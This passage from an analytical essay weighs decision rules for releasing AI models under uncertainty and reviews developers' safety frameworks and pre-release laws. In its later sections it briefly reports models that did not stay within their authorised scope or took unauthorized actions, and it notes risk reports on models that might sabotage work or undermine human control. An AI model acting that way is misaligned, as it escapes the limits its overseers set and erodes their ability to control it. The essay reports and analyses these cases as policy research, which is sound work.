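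Ben-Haim also points to evidence that foraging animals and investors in financial markets often behave as the method recommends. He argues that the strategy is probably a good one, since those who bet badly tend to lose out in both settings. Foragers and investors make many choices and survive most of their mistakes, so this is weak support for using the method when a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

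### What a release decision would need

Info-gap analysis needs a credible starting estimate of p, but the 0.5% used here was simply assumed. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be used instead, because they don't estimate p. When every option under consideration gets worse as p rises, however, the developer can report the highest acceptable p for each option, which requires no estimate and, in this example, keeps most of the method's benefit. At a minimum of 20, the highest acceptable p is 0.79% for wide release and 1.92% for limited release. An evaluator who believes p is 0.5% and one who believes it is 3% can both use those figures, and the second will see that neither kind of release is acceptable.

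The minimum is harder to replace. Some deciders already have one, for example when a regulator requires the probability of failure to be below one in a million a year. On the site Integration and Implementation Insights (2019), Ben-Haim advises people considering an innovation to identify the essential outcomes first. For a company, an essential outcome might be enough revenue to repay the cost of training. With a minimum of 20, the method would rank limited release first, but with a minimum of 40 it would rank wide release first, because no other option could provide that much. Raising the stated minimum therefore puts a more dangerous option first. At a minimum of 40, wide release tolerates an error of only 0.19, which is a warning, but a board that looked only at the ranking would miss it.

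A regulator might instead ask that a release leave the public no worse off than withholding, which sets the minimum at 0. Withholding then ranks first whatever the estimate, because it always yields 0. If the regulator raises the minimum to 1, withholding fails and limited release ranks first, with a tolerance of 6.5. The regulator would find it hard to justify so large a change in policy by a one-unit change in the minimum.

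The minimum can apply to the expected value or to the outcome itself. At a p of 1.92%, limited release has an expected value of 20, but that average includes a nearly 2% chance of losing 1,000 units. A minimum expected value doesn't protect someone who regards that loss as unacceptable. She could instead set a minimum for the outcome, but then every kind of release fails as soon as the horizon includes any chance that the model is dangerous, so she can only withhold the model.

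## The precautionary principle

A regulator who refuses any chance of losing 1,000 units must keep the model off the market. That is a strict form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The principle spread through environmental treaties from the 1980s onwards, partly in response to substances such as asbestos, which stayed in use until scientists had proved the link with lung disease. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that no definition is universally accepted.

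### Three versions with the same parts

In its mildest version, the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures merely because they lack full scientific certainty. The law professor Matthew Tokson applies this argument to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He accepts that a regulation's costs may still exceed its benefits.

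Another version of the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote it into the 1998 Wingspread statement, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment.

The strictest version restricts an activity whenever serious harm cannot be excluded. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a rule of this kind by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which removes an option if there is any probability above zero that its outcome falls below a fixed floor. In the release example, a floor of −5,000 removes wide release, and a floor of −500 removes limited release too. To apply the rule, the developer needs to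 know only that p is not zero.

Most versions of the principle combine a harm, a level of evidence and a response. Steel calls these parts the "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and argues that regulators should adjust them to each case. The last row of the table gives a version that Steel favours, quoted in Boyer (2019), *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*.

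| Version | Harm | Evidence that is enough | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are unproven | Take precautions; the proposer bears the burden of proof |
| World Charter for Nature | Potential adverse effects | Incomplete understanding of the effects | Do not proceed |
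| Steel | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |

A precautionary threshold is a level of evidence or capability that triggers a restriction before anyone has proved harm. If regulators require little evidence, they restrict more harmless activities, and if they require a lot, they let more harm happen before they act. AI companies write precautionary thresholds into their safety policies.

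People can disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, and it might save the lake, fail to save it, or prove unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway. The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they do nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 if they add it and 7 if they do nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Defenders of each rule have claimed that it expresses the precautionary principle.

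### Who has to prove what

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company that bears the burden of proof has to prove its product safe up to some standard, just as its opponents would otherwise have to prove harm up to some standard. Critics sometimes assume the company must prove perfect safety, which nobody could do, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception.

When the range of possible probabilities is wide, who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose the standard is to show which of two options has the higher expected value, and the evidence is consistent with any p from 0.1% to 5%. A regulator who must justify stopping wide release has to show that p is above 0.99%, and fails because p could be 0.1%. If the developer must justify wide release instead, it has to show that p is below 0.99%, and fails because p could be 5%. Limited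 release breaks even with withholding at 3.85%, which is also inside the range, so whoever bears the burden fails in that comparison too. A developer who has to meet this standard is in effect using maximin, since it must show that the lowest expected value of a release is above 0.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company has a reason not to look for harm if it may sell its product until someone proves harm, but a reason to run tests if it must show safety. She would divide the burden by requiring opponents to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm before the company has to supply information about its product. If its tests lowered the top of the range to 3%, the developer could justify limited release but not wide release.

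### The paralysis objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the mild version of the precautionary principle but criticizes the strong one, under which regulators must act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To be fair to its supporters, he assumes that a risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. He argues that the strong version rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some plausible risk.

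His examples include arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But because poorer people tend to be less healthy, spending $200 million on regulation could, by some estimates, cause as many as 30 deaths. Higher water bills might also push households towards private wells, which contain more arsenic. An official who must avoid any step that might cause deaths can neither keep the limit at 50 nor lower it to 10.

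Long drug trials similarly protect patients from bad medicines but delay access to good ones, and a country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook these effects because they attend to one danger at a time and feel losses more strongly than missed gains. Withholding an AI model could also lead to deaths, for instance by slowing medical research. The release example simply assumes that withholding is worth 0.

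The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle few people hold, because most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works better for the arsenic example than for a dispute in which each side says the other's policy could end in catastrophe.

### Steel's requirements and Sunstein's own version

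Steel argues that ignoring dangers below a fixed level of evidence does not remove the contradiction when the precaution's own harms reach that level. He also rejects considering only the danger that prompted the discussion. A doctor gives antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, but a health service writing a policy on antibiotics would be wrong to ignore resistant bacteria.

Steel's answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements:

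- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency requirement, regulators should prefer the less costly.

He applies this to climate change. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He counts only the first as a catastrophe, so a version of the principle triggered by catastrophe supports the tax without also opposing it. Regulators choose a suitable version by first setting a safety target, then picking the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle's advice consistent.

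A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The reviewer also thinks that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because he wants caution in the science, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself. For example, if evaluators believe that p is at most 2% but report 4% to be safe, a regulator using maximin would withhold the model, because limited release is worth −1.6 at 4%, although it is worth 19.2 at 2%.

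Sunstein has proposed his own principle for catastrophic harm, and Farber lists its versions from mildest to strictest. Under the mildest, regulators should consider catastrophes even if they are highly unlikely. Under a stronger version, they should buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with its size depending on the price. Under the strictest, which Sunstein thinks sometimes makes sense, they should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

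### A model that helps attackers and defenders

The replies are easiest to accept when only one option is dangerous. Suppose instead that the developer's model is very good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could use it to hack hospitals and power stations, but the people who run those systems could use it to repair the flaws first. If the developer withholds the model, attackers may get a similar tool elsewhere while defenders have none.

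Every option now has a plausible route to catastrophe. Wide release arms the attackers, withholding leaves the defenders exposed, and a model released only to the defenders might leak. The version in the last row of the first table therefore recommends against all three, which violates Steel's consistency requirement. To fix this, regulators would have to demand more evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evidence allows a probability of catastrophe of up to 5% for wide release, 1% for withholding and 0.4% for release only to defenders.

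| Remove an option if its probability of catastrophe could exceed | Options left |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 0.5% | Limited release |
| 2% | Limited release and withholding |
| 10% | All three |

The least demanding threshold that leaves any option is 0.4%, which leaves limited release. At 2%, two options remain, and efficiency favours limited release because withholding gives up more of the benefit. Steel's requirements therefore end the paralysis in this case.

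They do so by comparing probabilities that nobody knows well. If the evidence allowed for a 1.5% probability of a leak, the same procedure would choose withholding. Read strictly, the procedure always chooses the option with the lowest maximum probability of catastrophe, whatever its other drawbacks. If the developer could lower that maximum for withholding to 0.39% by privately reporting the flaws it had found, the procedure would reject limited release to reduce the maximum by 0.01 percentage points. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 units, that reduction is worth one unit.

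Sunstein's insurance version handles this case more sensibly. Moving from wide to limited release gives up 60 units if the model is safe and cuts the highest probability of catastrophe from 5% to 0.4%. Moving on to withholding gives up another 40 and raises that probability to 1%, so that step is not worth taking. It is harder to say how large a premium is reasonable. Farber reports that the economist William Nordhaus, who recommends a premium against climate catastrophe, admits the same difficulty. The strictest form of Sunstein's principle cannot be used to choose among the three options, because the worst case under each is a catastrophe.

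The result in this example depends heavily on the option of limited release. The OECD notes that the criticism that the principle causes paralysis applies especially when officials use it for yes-or-no decisions. A developer who could only release widely or not at all would have to accept a probability of catastrophe of up to 1%.

### Unfavourable surprises

These calculations cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (a 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2013), Grant and Quiggin defend the principle as a correction for unforeseen dangers. They compare an option with well-understood consequences to one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks underestimates the likely harm from the less understood option.

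In their main example, a decision-maker considering a project knows about a minor hazard but has never thought of a major one. She can pay for a study that would reveal the major hazard. Using the figures from the release example, suppose the developer puts p at 0.5%, which makes wide release worth 49.5, and the study costs 10. The developer knows of nothing the study could find that would change its decision, so it expects the study only to lower the value of release to 39.5. A developer that maximizes expected value therefore skips the study.

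A more sophisticated developer could reason from experience. If hazards that nobody had considered have spoiled similar decisions before, she has grounds to expect more of them, but no probability to use in a calculation. Grant and Quiggin therefore treat precaution as a rule of thumb and assess how well it would perform from the viewpoint of someone who knew every hazard.

A strong form of the precautionary principle excludes any strategy that is open to unfavourable surprises, as long as there is a secure option that surprises cannot affect. As Sunstein says, the rule might exclude every strategy if there is no secure option. Even when there is one, the rule is too cautious because it excludes the study. The developer might lose 10 units on the study and then learn that it cannot release the model, which is worse than withholding from the start.

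They therefore modify the rule to allow a strategy with a fallback that limits the damage. The developer pays for the study, releases the model if it finds nothing and withholds it otherwise. This yields 39.5 without a surprise and −10 with one. Since the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, the strategy beats withholding whenever a surprise is less likely than not. At even odds, its expected value is 14.75.

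The argument is a good reason to pay for tests that look pointless given the known risks. It also justifies withholding a model only if withholding is secure and the fallback exists. Withholding is not secure if attackers can get a similar tool elsewhere. As for the fallback, a developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but not to one that people have already downloaded.

The case for precaution requires most surprises to be unpleasant. In the historical record, Steel finds many cases in which governments responded to environmental problems late and at great cost, and relatively few in which they rushed into harmful regulation. Boyer points out that this record concerns public policy on health and environmental catastrophes, and that Steel applies his principle more widely than the record supports. AI release falls partly outside that record, and people also discover unexpected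 benefits in new technology.

### A residual state with bounds

Dominitz and Manski turn this argument into a formula. It uses the unlisted state from their work on degrees of membership, which they call the residual state. Some economists had proposed giving such a state a probability and a distribution of payoffs. Dominitz and Manski require only a weight and bounds on how much better the safe option would be in that state.

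Write μ for the weight, and L and U for the lower and upper bounds. Suppose wide release is ahead on the listed states by an amount A. A developer who adds up weighted payoffs across states then has three possible results:

- withhold if μL is at least A
- release widely if μU is at most A
- otherwise, no ranking

Minimax regret uses the upper bound instead. If L is not negative, the developer withholds when μU is at least R, the largest weighted regret from withholding in the listed states.

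With p at 0.5% as the only listed possibility, A and R are both 49.5. If the weight μ stays at 0.01, the upper bound U stays at 10,000, and the lower bound L is 0, then μL is 0 and μU is 100. The sum of weighted payoffs gives no ranking, while minimax regret favours withholding because 100 is more than 49.5. For the sum to favour withholding, L would have to be at least 4,950, so the developer would have to be sure that a danger it cannot describe is at least that bad. The belief that surprises are mostly unpleasant doesn't justify that certainty, so it supports caution much more readily under minimax regret than under the sum.

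Adding limited release as a third option changes the result again. If it loses a tenth as much as wide release in the residual state, its weighted regret there is at most 10, and its regret at 0.5% is 14.7. Its largest regret is therefore smaller than that of either other option, so the developer restricts access.

The choice depends mostly on the bounds set for unlisted harms and benefits. If unlisted benefits could be as large as unlisted harms, L is −10,000, and withholding has a weighted regret of 100 in the residual state, the same as wide release. If the benefits could be larger than the harms, the developer releases widely. If nobody can name an upper limit to the harm but the benefits are limited, withholding beats wide release for any positive weight on the residual state.

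Dominitz and Manski apply the idea to climate policy. If warming might exceed the forecasts of every existing model, earlier minimax-regret studies were too optimistic, and the safe option may be to cut emissions aggressively.

### The lower cut-off

A developer who took every conceivable danger seriously could never release anything, so a usable version of the principle needs a cut-off below which people may ignore a danger. Writers on risk call this a *de minimis* condition. The simplest cut-off is a fixed probability, such as 0.1%, but it has two faults even when all the probabilities are known.

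A probability cut-off ignores the size of the loss. A danger with a probability of 0.09% falls below the cut-off whether the loss would be 10,000 units or a million. Ignoring it leaves out 9 units of expected loss in the first case and 900 in the second, which is nine times the benefit of wide release. The result also depends on how people divide up the dangers. A 0.3% chance that the model helps someone make a weapon is above the cut-off, but if people split it into four scenarios of 0.075% each, all four fall below.

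A rule that ignores dangers with a probability below 0.1% requires an estimate of that probability, which is unavailable here. To ignore a danger, somebody has to show that its probability is below the cut-off, and a record without catastrophes could show that only after about 3,000 comparable releases. If the evidence were consistent with any probability from 0.01% to 5%, the danger could fall on either side of the cut-off, and the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.

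Tokson's version has the same gap, because he recommends maximin when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. He thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. He would base the estimates on past breakthroughs, misbehaving AI systems and the damage done by invasive species. But if each probability could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, so an estimate of 1% would be compatible with a risk anywhere from 0.04% to 27%.

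The philosopher David Resnik asks whether a threat is plausible instead of estimating its probability. Scientific arguments, such as those from analogy or precedent, can make a threat plausible even if it is almost impossible. This test works where scientists agree on which analogies are relevant, but they disagree about AI. Tokson relies on animal extinctions, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are irrelevant.

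Dominitz and Manski's weights avoid a sharp cut-off, because a state with a small weight has little influence unless the possible loss is large. In the two-option example, the residual state changes the decision only if its weight is above 49.5/10,000, or about 0.5%. If withholding could be better by 100,000 units, this threshold falls to about 0.05%. The threshold therefore falls as the possible loss grows, which corrects one fault of a fixed probability.

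Justifying a weight remains difficult, and evidence may not help. Dominitz and Manski say that test results should not change the weights under weighted minimax regret, at least in the standard theory where the decider commits to a procedure before seeing any data. A developer who starts with a weight of 0.4% would release widely and one who starts with 0.6% would withhold, and both would keep their weights whatever the tests found.

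## Release thresholds used by AI developers and regulators

AI companies rarely publish a probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Instead, the largest ones publish safety policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and state what the company will do if a model has one. The level of ability that triggers this response is called a capability threshold. These thresholds are precautionary because the company acts before any harm has happened. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed.

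### How a capability stands in for a probability

For a model to cause a catastrophe through misuse, it must be able to give dangerous help, and somebody must obtain that help and succeed with it. The probability of such a catastrophe is p = c × q, where c is the probability that the model has the ability and q is the probability that a model with the ability leads to a catastrophe once released. Evaluators can test for the ability in a laboratory, but they can't test q, which depends on criminals' intentions and public defences. Capability thresholds therefore base the decision on c. If tests show that the model lacks the ability, the company treats p as negligible. If they show that it has the ability, the company must add safeguards that lower q.

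The tests often leave c between 0 and 100%. Suppose evaluators put c, the chance that the developer's model has the ability, at 10%, and q at 5%. Then p is 0.5%, and wide release has the highest expected value. A developer that treats the model as dangerous because it cannot rule out the ability is applying maximin to c alone. It acts as if c were 100%, which raises p to 5% and makes withholding the best of the three options.

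Companies can usually also release the model widely with filters that block dangerous requests. Suppose the filters reduce the benefit to ordinary users by 5 units and prevent nine catastrophes in ten. Filtered release is then worth 95 − 1,009.5p, or 94.0 when p is 0.1% and 44.5 when it is 5%. It beats all three original options throughout the range, so the developer can choose it without knowing p, but does need to know how well the filters work. If they prevented only half of the catastrophes, filtered release would be worth −157 at 5%. A maximin developer would need them to prevent at least 81%.

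Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more general version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that developers can make the probability "very small" through training, testing and safeguards. He gives no figure. In the release example, 0.1% and 1% could both count as very small, but unfiltered wide release is worth 89.9 at 0.1% and −1 at 1%.

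### What crossing a threshold triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to such harm. OpenAI has since adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, according to a spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

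The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Evaluators set an alert threshold below each level so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches that level.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company first had to put in place a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports covering all its released models.

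| Framework | Threshold | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Put safeguards in place before release |
| | Critical | Put safeguards in place during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability level | Protect the model from theft, and approve a written safety case before release |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Thresholds requiring ASL-3 | Put ASL-3 safeguards in place before release, or pause |
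| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Revised thresholds | Report on the risk and the safeguards, with no automatic pause |

These frameworks still contain judgements of probability, but they express them in words. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind must bring it to an acceptable level. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend). It considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the two phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk is 0.4%, which would favour wide release in the example. If they mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, which would favour limited release.

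### Acting on what tests cannot exclude

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but, unlike with every earlier model, could not clearly rule this out. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the model did better than its predecessors in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. In one trial, people who used it to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and strengthened its protection against theft.

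On 17 July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards as a precaution to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 5 February 2026, it gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, also as a precaution, and began offering vetted security professionals wider access than other users.

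Anthropic acted similarly in the same month, although it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work inside the company, although the policy required such a report only for models over the threshold.

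In all four cases the company took on the burden of proof by treating its model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise, which is the precautionary reading of the evidence. As with the 5-unit filter, the precautions required little sacrifice compared with withholding the model, so these cases provide little evidence of how a company will behave when a precaution requires a large one. The rule also relies on the company to recognise that its tests are inconclusive. A developer with weak tests and a strong wish to release could decide that it had ruled the danger out.

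### Restricting who gets the model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, according to Gizmodo. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

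On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

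The highest rating in OpenAI's framework thus changed the form of the release but did not prevent it. This is close to Steel's approach, which favours the least burdensome precaution that does not itself risk a catastrophe. But the public version is safe only if determined users cannot get around its refusals. In the release example, the value of releasing the model falls quickly if they can.

By contrast, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This evidence concerned the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. Filters can block a user's dangerous request, but they help less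 when the model goes beyond an innocent one, which may be why restricted access was not enough. The decision resembles applying the minimum acceptable result in info-gap analysis, because OpenAI required a certain reliability and did not release a more capable model that fell short of it.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he gives two main purposes for the delay: to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)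 reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

The essay also discloses two restrictions on existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited full internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, describes the release pause as still in force. Rojas's wording suggests it had ended, which fits better with the company's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

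Amodei says the company delayed training to hold itself to a higher standard; no test result or incident triggered the delay. The nearest formal rule is therefore Sunstein's margin of safety, which works like insurance. The delay was six weeks, and Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

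One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether Anthropic's delay might only mean that it had finished pretraining one generation of models and was using its computers for the later stages of training, as planned. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know the original schedule and Anthropic has published no test that would show when the delay should end. In an interview with Fortune (2026) about the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

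Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long.

### Safety margins

A test score can understate a model's danger, so a company may act well before the model reaches the threshold. The distance between the point at which it acts and the threshold is a safety margin.

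Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at an ability of 100 on some scale. Evaluators may miss up to a fifth of what the model can do because they haven't found the best way to prompt it. After release, users may raise its ability by another quarter with new tools. A model that scores s could then reach s ÷ 0.8 × 1.25, or about 1.56 times s. To be sure that the model's ability stays below 100, the developer has to act at a score of 64. A model that scores 70 is probably not dangerous, but the developer can't rule it out. If evaluators might miss half of the model's ability, the developer would have to act at 40.

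Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to justify such a number. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should give warning when a model had about one-sixth of the effective computing power at which it would reach the dangerous ability. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal, because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. By August 2026, its Risk Report listed as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they can, past results don't show how wide the buffer should be.

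Wide margins can cause false alarms. With the line at 64, every model that scores between 64 and 100 is treated like one that scores above 100, although some are harmless. Margins also accumulate if the evaluators, the safety team and the board each add their own. A reviewer criticised Steel's version of the precautionary principle for this kind of multiple counting.

How much this matters depends on the restriction. Filters that give up 5 units are worth having in the release example whenever p is above about 0.06%, so a developer can accept many false alarms. Withholding the model gives up as much as 100 units, which makes a wide margin much harder to defend. A company could therefore reasonably set a low threshold for filters and a higher one for withholding.

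### Test scores, benefits and rivals

Some criteria leave less to judgement. Under its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aims to release a model only if, in tests, it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. An outsider with the same questions could check the result. But this threshold has no obvious connection to the probability of a catastrophe. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in twenty attempts would be 64%.

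Other companies include the model's benefits in the decision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 commits the company to weighing them against the risks, whereas benefits don't count under a pure capability threshold. Including benefits brings the decision closer to an expected-value calculation. In the release example, doubling the benefits of both kinds of release raises the break-even probability between them from 0.66% to 1.32%. This is sensible if the benefits are real, but a company can estimate its sales far more easily than the probability of a catastrophe, so it may give the benefits more attention.

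Anthropic's current policy also takes account of what competitors do. According to GovAI's summary, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a hostile and unsigned essay, says the company now has to pause only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. The company's reason, quoted in PC Gamer, is that a world in which one developer stops and less careful ones carry on could be "less safe". Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, and the company used that freedom in the November delays.

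The other frameworks also mention competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms that the risk has changed and announces the decision. Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

One of StanislavKrym's readers used numbers to argue against stopping alone. If AI development has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This is correct if Anthropic's work replaces the rival's. If the rival continues anyway, the chance that both efforts go well is at most 60%, and it is 48% if they are independent. Going ahead then makes things worse, unless it also makes the rival safer or provides a defence against the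 rival's models. Amodei claims it does both. He writes that other companies copy practices that help Anthropic recruit, and that carefully built models are among the best tools against careless ones. The argument seems weak when applied to a single release, because releasing a dangerous model does not take a competitor's off the market.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed must:

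1. set criteria for an acceptable level of each risk, normally as tiers of model ability;
2. test the model, with independent evaluators unless an exception applies;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, after adding a safety margin;
4. send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced them, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. The code also requires the margin to allow for abilities that grow after the assessment, tests that miss what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. These closely match the invented factors that moved the line from 100 to 64. But the code sets no figure for the margin or for acceptable risk, and the company proposes both.

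The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such prohibition. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of that risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must therefore follow their own thresholds, but the Act does not prohibit lenient ones.

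The federal government has gone less far. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test for identifying a "covered frontier model" (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Developers of such a model may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive it.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this with aircraft certification. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because aviation regulators can use a long record of accidents to decide what failure rate is acceptable, while an AI regulator would have to define "unacceptable" without being able to estimate the probability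 of catastrophe. By November Amodei had extended the proposal to training and to use inside the company, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO also wants states to remain free to go further than any federal law in most areas. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress earlier seems to conflict with this position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model.

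### Who draws and redraws the line

Companies have practical reasons to set their own thresholds. They know their models best and can correct mistakes quickly. For example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, found that rushed testing gave poorer results, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

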